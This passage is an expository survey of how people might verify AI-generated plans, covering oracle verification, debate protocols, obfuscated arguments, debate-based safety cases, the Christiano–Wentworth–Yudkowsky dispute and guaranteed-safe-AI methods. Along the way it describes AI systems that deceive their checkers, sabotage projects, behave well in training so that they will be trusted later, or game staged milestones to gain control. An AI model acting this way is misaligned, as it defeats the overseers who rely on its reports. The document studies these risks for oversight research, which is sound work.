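Chen and colleagues also consider oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The computation then doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions it asked and F for the answers, and gives a cryptographic argument that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, learns G(u) and F(u), asks the oracle about G(u), and checks that the answer is F(u).

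If any recorded answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial the oracle would produce, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. In the three-bit example, a false line could cross the true one at most once. If the number system is large enough, checking a random point will therefore almost certainly reveal the difference.

The oracle has to answer questions about points like (2, 5, 3), so a person can't serve as the oracle, but a database can, because a standard method extends any table of yes-or-no entries to such a polynomial. Chen and colleagues give the web as an example. For a hospital's past records, a trusted party would have to hold them all and compute the extended values on request. A planner could then prove a claim such as "in these records, patients who received this treatment recovered in 72% of cases", and the verifier would need only one value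 from the record-keeper. The proof would not show whether future patients will respond in the same way.

### Plans with one decisive uncertainty

Suppose the city's assessment of its tuberculosis programme rests on 500 expert judgements, one of which is whether the next council will pay for treatment in the third year. If the answer is no, the programme fails whatever the other 499 answers are. Changing one answer in 500 changes the verdict, so the assessment is robust only for values of ε below 1/500. Chen and colleagues exclude such values because they allow no answer to change, which makes the definition empty. A verifier using spot checks would have to ask at least about as many questions as the assessment contains.

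Many plans depend on a single element. A flood defence may depend on one pump, and a course of treatment on one diagnosis. A plan is more likely to be robust if it is assessed by averaging many small judgements and passes by a wide margin. An example is a programme of 500 separate local projects of which 300 need to succeed.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This does not always reduce the verifier's work. Suppose 101 experts judge each part of the earlier plan, whose 1,000 parts all need approval. If 80 of them reject one part, the prover has to falsify 30 answers to reverse the majority. Those 30 make up only 0.03% of the 101,000 answers in the record, so the verifier would need almost 7,000 spot checks, compared with 1,000 questions if it asked one expert about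 each part. Redundancy also doesn't help if all the experts make the same mistake about the council.

If the verifier knows which question is decisive, he can investigate it himself and use the protocol for the rest. He can learn this from an honest planner, but a dishonest one has good reason to withhold it. The verifier also needs grounds to believe that the remaining computation is robust, which the protocol assumes but does not test. Chen and colleagues list two open problems, namely which realistic tasks are robust and how to formalise the use of redundancy, and they have not yet tested their protocols in practice.

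Chen and colleagues' protocols also require a written description of the computation, including the points at which it consults the oracle. A hospital with fixed rules for combining specialists' opinions has such a description, but a council that weighs fewer infections against less money for schools may not. They leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to specify. In their model, the oracle can also answer immediately. For the tuberculosis programme, an expert can give an opinion today on whether the next council will pay, and the verifier can confirm that the planner reported that opinion correctly. But the oracle cannot supply the decision itself, because the council has not made it yet.

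## What can a debate between two systems certify about a plan?

A judge who cannot find the flaws in a plan can ask a second system to look for them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, but Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

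*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of two debaters arguing about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of argument until the judge can settle what remains of it, without listing all the advantages of either place. A debater needs to expose only one flaw, however many arguments the opponent has made, and the judge examines only that flaw.

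### An inflated cure rate

The same game can test a numerical claim. Suppose Alice claims that the test-and-match policy cures 80% of pneumonia patients, when the true figure is 72%. The judge asks her to split the claim by illness. The two rates she gives must average 80%, so she claims 80% for both bacterial and fungal cases. Bob knows that both rates are too high and picks the bacterial cases.

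Alice now has to split these patients by test result. She can truthfully say that 80% of patients with a correct result recover, but to keep the average at 80% she must claim the same for patients with a wrong result. Bob challenges the second claim. Those patients have a bacterial illness and receive the antifungal drug, which cures none of them according to the model. The judge can look this up, so Alice loses.

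If a total is too high, at least one of its parts must be too high, so an honest Bob can always choose such a branch unless Alice's figures are right. For a year of weekly decisions about a patient described by 40 yes-or-no entries, the debaters could split the claim one entry at a time. After about 2,080 splits, a single run would remain, and the judge would check whether it ended in recovery. Bob could also point the judge to a single false entry in a value table, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

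Irving and colleagues prove that debates with polynomially many statements can settle every problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. If only one debater makes a statement, the judge can check only claims in NP. Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Forty side effects and one question

An interactive proof with one prover can also verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, but this result does not hold when the computation depends on an oracle such as a patient's judgement. The sum-check protocol would then end with a question about a patient who could not exist, whereas a debate ends with an ordinary question.

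Suppose that a treatment has 40 possible side effects, and Alice claims that the patient would find it worthwhile in 700 billion of the 1.1 trillion combinations. She splits her count by whether nausea occurs, Bob picks the half where her count is wrong, and they continue through the other side effects. After 40 splits one combination remains, and the judge asks the patient whether the treatment would be worthwhile in that case. This argument treats the patient as a black box, so it works for any oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses two competing provers for this reason.

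The judge also needs to read little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge who consults the transcript a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly and no others. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some fixed extra advice for each input length. For an input of length one million, log n (to base 2) is about 20.

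The debaters do far more work. To choose the right half, Bob must know how the patient would answer hundreds of billions of questions. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob is as able as Alice. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute, so they suggest letting one AI system play both sides.

### When a debater chooses the luck

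If the debaters can't calculate exact values, Alice might show the judge a single simulated run instead. She says how the run ends and what the situation is halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice describes the situation at the midpoint of that half, and so on until the judge has to check only one step. A run of a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds.

Irving and colleagues note that this method fails when the steps are random. Suppose a patient improves each week with probability 1/2. Alice can show a run of 52 improvements in a row, and each week looks plausible, although the chance of such a run is one in 4.5 quadrillion. Bob has no faulty step to point to. He could present a run in which the patient dies, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a typical run.

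Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation deterministic, so the theorem would still apply. Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially in a chaotic environment, and they leave the problem open.

### A plan with its justification

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate to handle random steps and limit the debaters' workload. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs much less.

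In the version that applies to plans, Alice first produces a witness, which is a plan in ordinary language with a step-by-step justification of why the plan would have the desired result. People must be able to check the justification by reading all of it, though that may take thousands of judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems with witnesses of this kind arguably the most important for safety.

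The method therefore starts from a plan that already has a certificate, and reduces the time a human needs to check that certificate. If a plan's quality depends on 2^100 outcomes and no argument of manageable length establishes it, Alice has no certificate to offer.

The simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier ones it relies on. The judge asks the same number of questions for an argument of 100 steps as for one of 100,000. This resembles checking one line of a formal proof, except that Bob has to find the bad line.

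If 100 specialists judge whether the next council will pay for tuberculosis treatment, 75 might say yes and 25 no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this variation with an oracle that gives a fresh random answer each time. Alice claims that a procedure for checking her plan accepts it with probability at least 2/3. The procedure has T steps, each producing a yes or a no, and some of these answers come from human judgement. The debate goes through the steps in order.

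1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes, given the earlier answers it depends on. For the council, she says 0.75.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.85, the sum of 1.47 becomes 0.47.
3. The answer is yes if this result is no greater than Alice's probability. Since 0.47 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if the specialist had said yes.
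4. Bob stops the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate at a question, the judge puts that question to the oracle many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close to the probability she gave; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge decides based on the last answer.

Alice can no longer choose how chance events turn out, because the combined number is completely random as long as one debater picks honestly. She can still misstate a probability, but the judge can test that.

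### Small errors at every step

If Alice is slightly wrong at every step, the errors may add up and change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the procedure's chance of accepting the plan must change by less than K × ε.

Under their Theorem 6.2, the judge needs on the order of K² questions to the oracle. The honest debaters need time on the order of K² × T × log T. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, so a single debate is weak evidence. Taking the majority verdict from about 130 debates would reduce the chance of error to roughly 1%.

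The square comes from sampling. Errors of about 1/K at every step could reverse the verdict, so the judge must be able to detect an error of that size at the step where Bob stops. Estimating a probability to within 1/K takes on the order of K² samples.

Suppose a plan has 60 steps, all of which must succeed, and specialists are certain that each one will. If each step actually had a 0.001 chance of failing, the plan's chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.999^60, or about 0.942. That drop is about 58 times as large as the error in each step, and the ratio approaches 60 for smaller errors. K is therefore about 60, the number of steps, and K² is about 3,600.

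The judge could run the whole checking procedure himself by asking 60 questions. About 25 runs, or 1,500 questions, would distinguish an acceptance rate of 2/3 from one of 1/3 with 95% confidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For this plan, that square root is less than 8.

The published constants make the comparison much worse. When Bob stops the debate, the judge draws 192 × d² × ln 100 samples, where d is 150 × K. For K = 60, this is about 72 billion samples.

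Plans that combine many separate judgements have a smaller K. Suppose a programme consists of 500 local projects, more than half must succeed, and specialists give each a 60% chance, independently of the others. K is then about 7, well below the square root of 500, so the theorem implies a saving for large enough programmes of this kind. With 500 projects, however, the formula gives about a billion samples, whereas one run of the full procedure takes 500 questions.

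Even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples. With that many, the protocol would save questions only for arguments with roughly 800,000 steps or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean version. Better constants would reduce the number of samples, but K = 1 would still take about 2.7 million for 95% confidence. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, given that the judge's estimate must be accurate to within 1/1,200.

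### Endorsement by people and success in the world

If Alice wins, the judge has evidence that people would endorse her argument after reviewing all of it, but no separate evidence that the plan will work. Suppose every specialist believes a flood pump never breaks. Alice can then correctly state that they will approve the pump with probability 1. Bob has no error to report even if he knows that such pumps often break, because the protocol tests predictions of what the specialists will say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and leave open whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

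Their oracle may also supply observations of the world, such as sensor readings. But the judge must be able to repeat an observation to estimate its probability, so it can't estimate how the council will vote, because the vote happens only once. Irving and colleagues make the related point that debating the result of a coin flip is useless if the coin is never revealed.

For systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate about each action. A year of weekly treatment would then involve 52 debates. Each could use the latest test results, so the debaters would not have to cover every possible history at the start. But the value of the first treatment still depends on later ones, so the first debate has to consider what might happen afterward.

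Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to judge debates only during training. After training, the two systems still debate, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Anyone who approves a plan this way relies on Bob having learned to object when he should.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can win even when the opponent knows that the argument is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with prime numbers.

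For example, before Lu factored RSA-260, a quick test could show that it was not prime, but nobody could name a factor. Suppose Alice had claimed at the time that it was prime. She could have divided the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserted of each range that it contained no factor. Bob would have known that at least one assertion was false, but neither he nor Alice could have said which. If he had picked a range at random, he would almost certainly have challenged a true assertion and lost.

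A plan can hide a flaw in the same way. Suppose Alice divides the tuberculosis programme into 200 parts and argues that each is sound. Bob has simulated the programme thousands of times and knows that it usually fails, but the failures come from combinations of events that he cannot trace to any one part. If Bob could win just by saying that there is a flaw somewhere, he could defeat sound plans too.

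According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may start making such arguments without anyone designing them. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the full argument, so that any error is in a step a person can judge. This is very demanding. For example, a programmer would have to document in advance why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism. A planner who relies on a feel for similar cases may be unable to write out the full argument.

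### An opponent who estimates probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns points when Bob's successive estimates disagree in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses the same number of points.

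Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice's reward is then almost zero, and Bob is penalized very little for admitting that he can't find the flaw.

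The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. Suppose a plan works only if all ten of its parts succeed, and all ten will. Bob says exactly one part will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one. His estimate of each part's chance of failure is off by only 0.1, but his claim implies that the plan is certain to fail. Alice can't expose a large error in his estimate for any single part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to change to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. For a plan whose ten parts must all succeed,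 ρ is 10, because making one randomly chosen part fail changes each part's answer with probability only 1/10 but always changes the conclusion.

The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to break down her claim. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice then earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times her share of correct answers, plus a small error η. This limit doesn't require a stable breakdown. If no stable breakdown exists, the protocol rejects Alice's argument, even if the plan is good.

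The protocol does not help with long chains of necessary steps. If a plan has 1,024 steps that must all succeed, and Alice splits it in half ten times, each split has a ρ of 2. A useful training signal then takes on the order of 2^10 debates, or about one per step. Bob could do as well by challenging steps at random.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This part of the factor is 128 for two subclaims but over 10 billion for ten. The theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find the right Bob either. The proof constructs him with an algorithm that needs exponential computing power to determine the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar.

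An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim on its own. The corrected guarantee still concerns an average over many questions, so a system could satisfy it and be wrong about the particular plan a city is about to adopt.

### Problems without a known solution

*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists open problems. The institute expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable step, such as a misreading of the original question, that could ruin everything that follows. In the tuberculosis programme, the council's vote is such a step. The institute asks whether something like the error correction in computers could make unstable arguments stable.

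Redundant evidence helps only if the pieces are independent. A programme of five hundred local projects can look robust even if they all depend on the same drug supplier. The institute warns that an AI system could present many pieces of evidence that seem separate but come from one source. It also wants a protocol in which the estimator can block questions that people tend to answer wrongly.

Another open problem is that, according to the institute, the current theorems guarantee nothing about the outcome of a debate when nobody can give a reliably correct answer to the question. The institute would like protocols that at least return the system's honest best guess, which may be the most an overseer can ask for when a five-year plan's outcome is uncertain.

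### Experiments with known answers

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels, while the two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

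These results required the liar to name a digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A planner that must commit to a specific forecast is likewise easier to catch than one that can reinterpret its plan under questioning.

Liars did best when they claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to the empty places where an 8 would have had a line. The experiment also favoured debate in a way that matters for plans, because neither side could fake a pixel and the researchers had the right label for every image.

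*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises later experiments with language models and people, published up to 2024. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as the text of a story. It did not improve accuracy when the judges had the same or nearly the same information as the debaters. Most of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions with known answers, and short debates that did not break arguments down very far.

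A debater can settle a question about a story by quoting a passage, but can't quote anything that shows how a plan will turn out. We therefore learn more from the experiments about whether debate helps a judge who hasn't read the evidence than about whether it helps him assess a forecast. Buhl and colleagues list several basic questions that were still open in 2025, including whether training reliably leads debaters to their best strategies and whether instability is a problem in practice.

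### A plan that happens once

Buhl and colleagues examine what debate would contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They consider an AI company that uses an AI agent for research. The agent works in a data centre without outside connections for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and delivers something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

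The argument consists of four claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, and good play makes it correct in all but a small fraction of cases. Its error rate stays low in use because the company keeps judging its actions by debate and retraining it. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

The last claim requires a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. More precisely, the most that one decision can cost, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, and that sabotaging a project would take 50 bad actions. The agent would make only about ten errors, and the company would probably be safe even if all ten were deliberate. (These figures are invented.)

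This argument does not apply to a single irreversible plan. If a city builds one flood barrier on a system's advice, one bad decision is enough to cause a disaster, even if the system rarely errs on other decisions. Retraining the system after the flood would not undo the damage. Buhl and colleagues agree that their last two claims fail in high-stakes settings, where the company must also worry that the agent behaved well in training only so that it would be trusted later.

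They propose putting the agent's final paper through several debates and using it only if it passes them all. A city could treat a plan the same way. If each debate independently let through one bad plan in a hundred, three debates would let through one in a million. But if the judges share a mistaken belief about the river, a plan that passes the first debate because of that belief will probably pass the other two.

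Buhl and colleagues also suggest applying debate and retraining to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They expect this to reduce but not eliminate the risk in high-stakes settings. They don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques, even for low-stakes research. One weakness they identify is that a sound research plan may rest on a researcher's taste, which is hard to break into steps a judge can check.

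## Does it help to accept only plans that can be checked?

The hardness theorems apply to a checker who must judge every plan correctly, but a real overseer can refuse any plan he doesn't understand. If enough good plans come with support that he can check, he can use those and ignore the rest. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much this helps, because they expect people to rely on plans from systems that know far more than their overseers.

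### Is checking easier than doing?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the most pessimistic answer, that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. The plans he has in mind are for "pivotal acts", actions powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He argues that a system able to plan such an act would consider options that people overlook, and that its actions would affect the world through processes that nobody fully understands, so people could not tell from reading the plan whether the results would be good. People could foresee every effect only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field. He compares this to showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century,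 who could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold.

This argument is strongest against an overseer who tries to trace every consequence, but sometimes he needs to know much less. Treating pneumonia with the plain antibiotic avoids one kind of liver failure because the treatment doesn't include the drug that causes it. Similarly, a barrier certificate can bound the risk of a flood without predicting how the river will behave. However, both guarantees depend on a model that includes everything relevant, and a more knowledgeable planner may use parts of the world that the overseer's model leaves out.

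Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important idea that he could not have had himself. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the known observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Christiano believes the same of less exact fields, such as philosophy, particularly if authors must justify their work convincingly. For software, he assumes that the checker can use the program, get clear explanations and have the author write good tests. However, audits of programming benchmarks have found many bad tests.

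Christiano also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of risk. If he is right, people can get much of what they need from work they can check piece by piece.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks there is approximately zero chance that Christiano is right about checking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that if he thoroughly researched his refrigerator, desk or another purchase, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI systems, because they don't know what to look for. He still sees a significant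 chance that delegating most of this research will succeed.

The two men are partly making different claims. Christiano compares the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work, while the refrigerator example shows only that checking is hard. A buyer who misses a fault in a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one. A review that finds 90% of the faults in a tenth of the time the work took is good enough for a shopping app, but not for a plan in which a single missed fault could kill thousands of people.

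*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the problem had not yet arisen with the AI models of its time. Overseers could still understand what those models did by reading the records, and needed help mainly because the records were long. This is weak evidence about whether overseers could understand a system that plans better than they do.

### Rejecting a plan and asking for another

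No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But it is easy to write a program that stops, and Wentworth has used this example to argue that producing something can be easier than checking it. Christiano replies that the overseer can ask for a program that obviously stops, such as one without loops, and reject anything else. The overseer then doesn't need a method that works for every program.

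An overseer who rejects every plan he can't check gives up completeness, since he will turn down many good plans, but he can keep soundness, which means never approving a bad one. The hardness theorems imply that not every good plan can have a short certificate, but the plans he accepts may still have one. Soundness alone is easy, because rejecting every plan achieves it. The policy is useful only if some valuable plans have support that he can check.

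Planners can often create that support as they work. For example, someone who makes a number like RSA-260 by multiplying two primes can hand over the factors. A planner who builds a treatment policy around a few well-understood outcomes can show the calculation that led to it. Many websites use the same approach when they let visitors format comments with a few simple symbols instead of full web code, because it is hard to check that arbitrary code is harmless. Visitors lose some features, but the site no longer has to check arbitrary code.

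Asking again does not help if the planner has no such support to give, and it gives bad plans more chances to be accepted. Suppose an overseer wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals and the planner has only bad ones to offer. If his errors are independent, the probability that he accepts at least one of 100 proposals is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This can happen even if the planner intends no deception, because the overseer selects the plan that passes his check.

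Being stricter helps only if it removes a larger share of the bad plans than of the good ones. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is good, and that the overseer accepts every good proposal and 1% of the bad ones. About half of the plans he accepts are then bad. If he demands clearer writing and this halves his acceptance of both kinds, he waits twice as long for each accepted plan, and half of them are still bad. But if he never accepts a bad plan, he can reject nine good plans in ten and still get good plans by looking at about ten times as many proposals.

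Training intensifies the selection. When developers reward an AI system for plans that convince a checker, they reward persuasive errors as well as sound reasoning. *The Verification Horizon* describes every verifier as a proxy for what people intend, and warns that training widens the gap between the two.

Wentworth makes a related argument that, of all the possible ten-page proposals that would look good to a person, only a tiny fraction would also be good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. Christiano objects that the same argument applies to proposals by humans and ignores how skilled the checker is. Planners don't pick proposals at random, so that fraction alone can't show how often an accepted plan is bad. It matters more whether the planner finds it easier to do good work or to fake it. Christiano thinks faking is easier when the evaluation is short, but that good work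 soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth replies that people can make their thinking visible to others, which is harder to fake than a finished proposal. But an AI system that thinks very differently from us might find it easier to invent a readable line of reasoning than to follow one.

Critics help most when they can point to a specific flaw. Christiano notes that it is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. He looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Wentworth answers that nobody would notice the hardest cases, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that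 take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or testing people in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. Even if each flaw is easy to confirm, fixing one after another does not establish that none remain. In an obfuscated argument, critics may know there is an error but be unable to locate it.

### Two meanings of "problem"

Wentworth also argues that most real-world problems are outside NP. He can't write a logical formula that is true of a refrigerator exactly when it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. A supposed proof wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

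A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that he uses "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely defined question, such as how many assignments satisfy a given formula. A computer can answer that question by trying every assignment and counting, though this may take an enormous amount of computing. Nobody can describe a computation, however slow, that would find the best refrigerator for Wentworth. If he had a fast program that scored refrigerators by his values, he could score them all and buy the best one, and the problem would be in P.

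This objection weakens any attempt to settle the dispute with complexity theory. The conjecture that P differs from NP doesn't show that everyday work is easier to check than to do, and the PP-completeness of plan evaluation doesn't show that a city council can't judge a flood defence. Both apply only after someone has written down a model, a plan and a threshold.

The overseer can get around a missing definition by checking something narrower. For example, he can check that a refrigerator fits a 60-centimetre gap and uses less than 150 kilowatt-hours a year. But if he buys on those two measurements alone, manufacturers have a reason to meet them at the expense of everything else, such as quietness and durability. A planner that knows which claims the overseer will check may likewise satisfy those claims at the expense of the rest of the plan.

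### Staged plans

One way to make a plan easier to check is to divide it into short stages, each with a measurable result, and to keep the option of stopping. For example, the city with the tuberculosis programme could rent one van for three months before buying any. It would continue only if the van had screened at least 2,000 people. It could then treat the first 100 patients, and expand the programme only if at least 85 of them finished their six months of tablets. (These figures are invented.)

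The city can check directly whether each stage produced the promised result. It can also check in advance how much money it could lose before the next review. If the contract lets it return the van after three months, it can lose at most three months' rent and wages, whatever happens to the rest of the plan.

Short stages also make a model's predictions more reliable. The simulator in the flood-pump example, whose error reached 0.63 over 1,000 steps, is off by about 0.01 over ten. An overseer who can see the situation after every ten steps can start the next prediction from what actually happened. He then no longer has to rely on the 1,000-step forecast for every decision, though that forecast is no more accurate than before.

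In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts that AI systems will carry out large technological projects in a similar way. He expects developers to train them on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large collaborations, at first with many humans involved. People could then check the systems' claims about small tasks against the results thousands of times.

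A milestone is weaker evidence about the plan as a whole. The van may screen 2,000 people on schedule, but that is little use if the next council refuses to pay for their treatment. Wentworth gives the example of 100 workers building an expensive product that works only if each does his part correctly. One worker makes a backup connector, and the product fails at its launch. Even then he can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. Testing each part separately would help, but it would miss failures that occur only when the parts work together.

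Some harms appear after the last useful review. Patients who stop their tablets early can develop resistant infections, and a resistant strain may take years to spread through the city. The three-month review would show only that the van was busy. Rare harms are also easy to miss. If none of the first 100 patients suffers liver failure, the city can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%.

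Other plans contain a step that nobody can divide or undo. A city can test the pumps and gates of a flood barrier, but it can't find out whether the barrier will keep the town dry by building a tenth of it. If the city has to demolish the old defences first, the early stages may be the most dangerous.

A dishonest planner has good reason to meet every early target. An adviser who wants control of the city's budget will perform well until he gets it, so the first half of a harmful plan may look just like the first half of a good one. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn a lot from weaker AI systems whose failures they survive, but can't learn from an error that kills everyone. Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try, but he thinks experiments before it can teach us a great deal. An overseer therefore learns more from early stages when they closely resemble the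 later, more dangerous ones and the planner can't tell them apart.

### Proofs about a model of the world

An overseer can also demand a formal guarantee before the plan begins. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that covers every input, or a reliable upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification. If neither is possible, it may be an estimate that approaches a correct bound as computing time increases.

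Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. Their example is a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help from its test driver. They say its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, although a car with exactly that rate would pass the test about 37% of the time. Changing conditions are a more serious difficulty. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the test no longer shows how safe the car is. This is a particular problem for long plans, and a powerful AI system may create situations that no test included.

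The world model is supposed to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Suppose the hospital treating pneumonia knows only that its blood test is right between 70% and 95% of the time. The test-and-match policy then cures between 56% and 76% of patients. A cautious certificate would guarantee a cure rate of at least 56%, which is correct for any test accuracy in the known range. But if the hospital requires a cure rate of 70%, it will reject the policy even if the true cure rate is 72%.

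The guarantee also fails if the model leaves something out. Suppose one patient in ten has viral pneumonia, which neither drug cures. If the test is 70% accurate for the other patients, the overall cure rate is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 50%. The proof of 56% contains no mistake, so checking it again would not reveal the missing illness. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the model, including cases where nobody can give probabilities, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to include.

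David Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aims, published in early 2024, were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what they do. The programme has since changed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the teams applying for the next phase of its machine-learning work, because he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without that work.

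Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI systems and people write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The choice of cybersecurity has good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

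Checkable plans for cities and hospitals are further off. Ammann lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials among possible later applications, and describes planning tools whose recommendations would come with guarantees relative to a formal model. For scientific models of epidemics, for example, she suggests the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent model of the tuberculosis programme would not contradict itself or the evidence supplied, but its estimate of the chance of a resistant strain could still be wrong.

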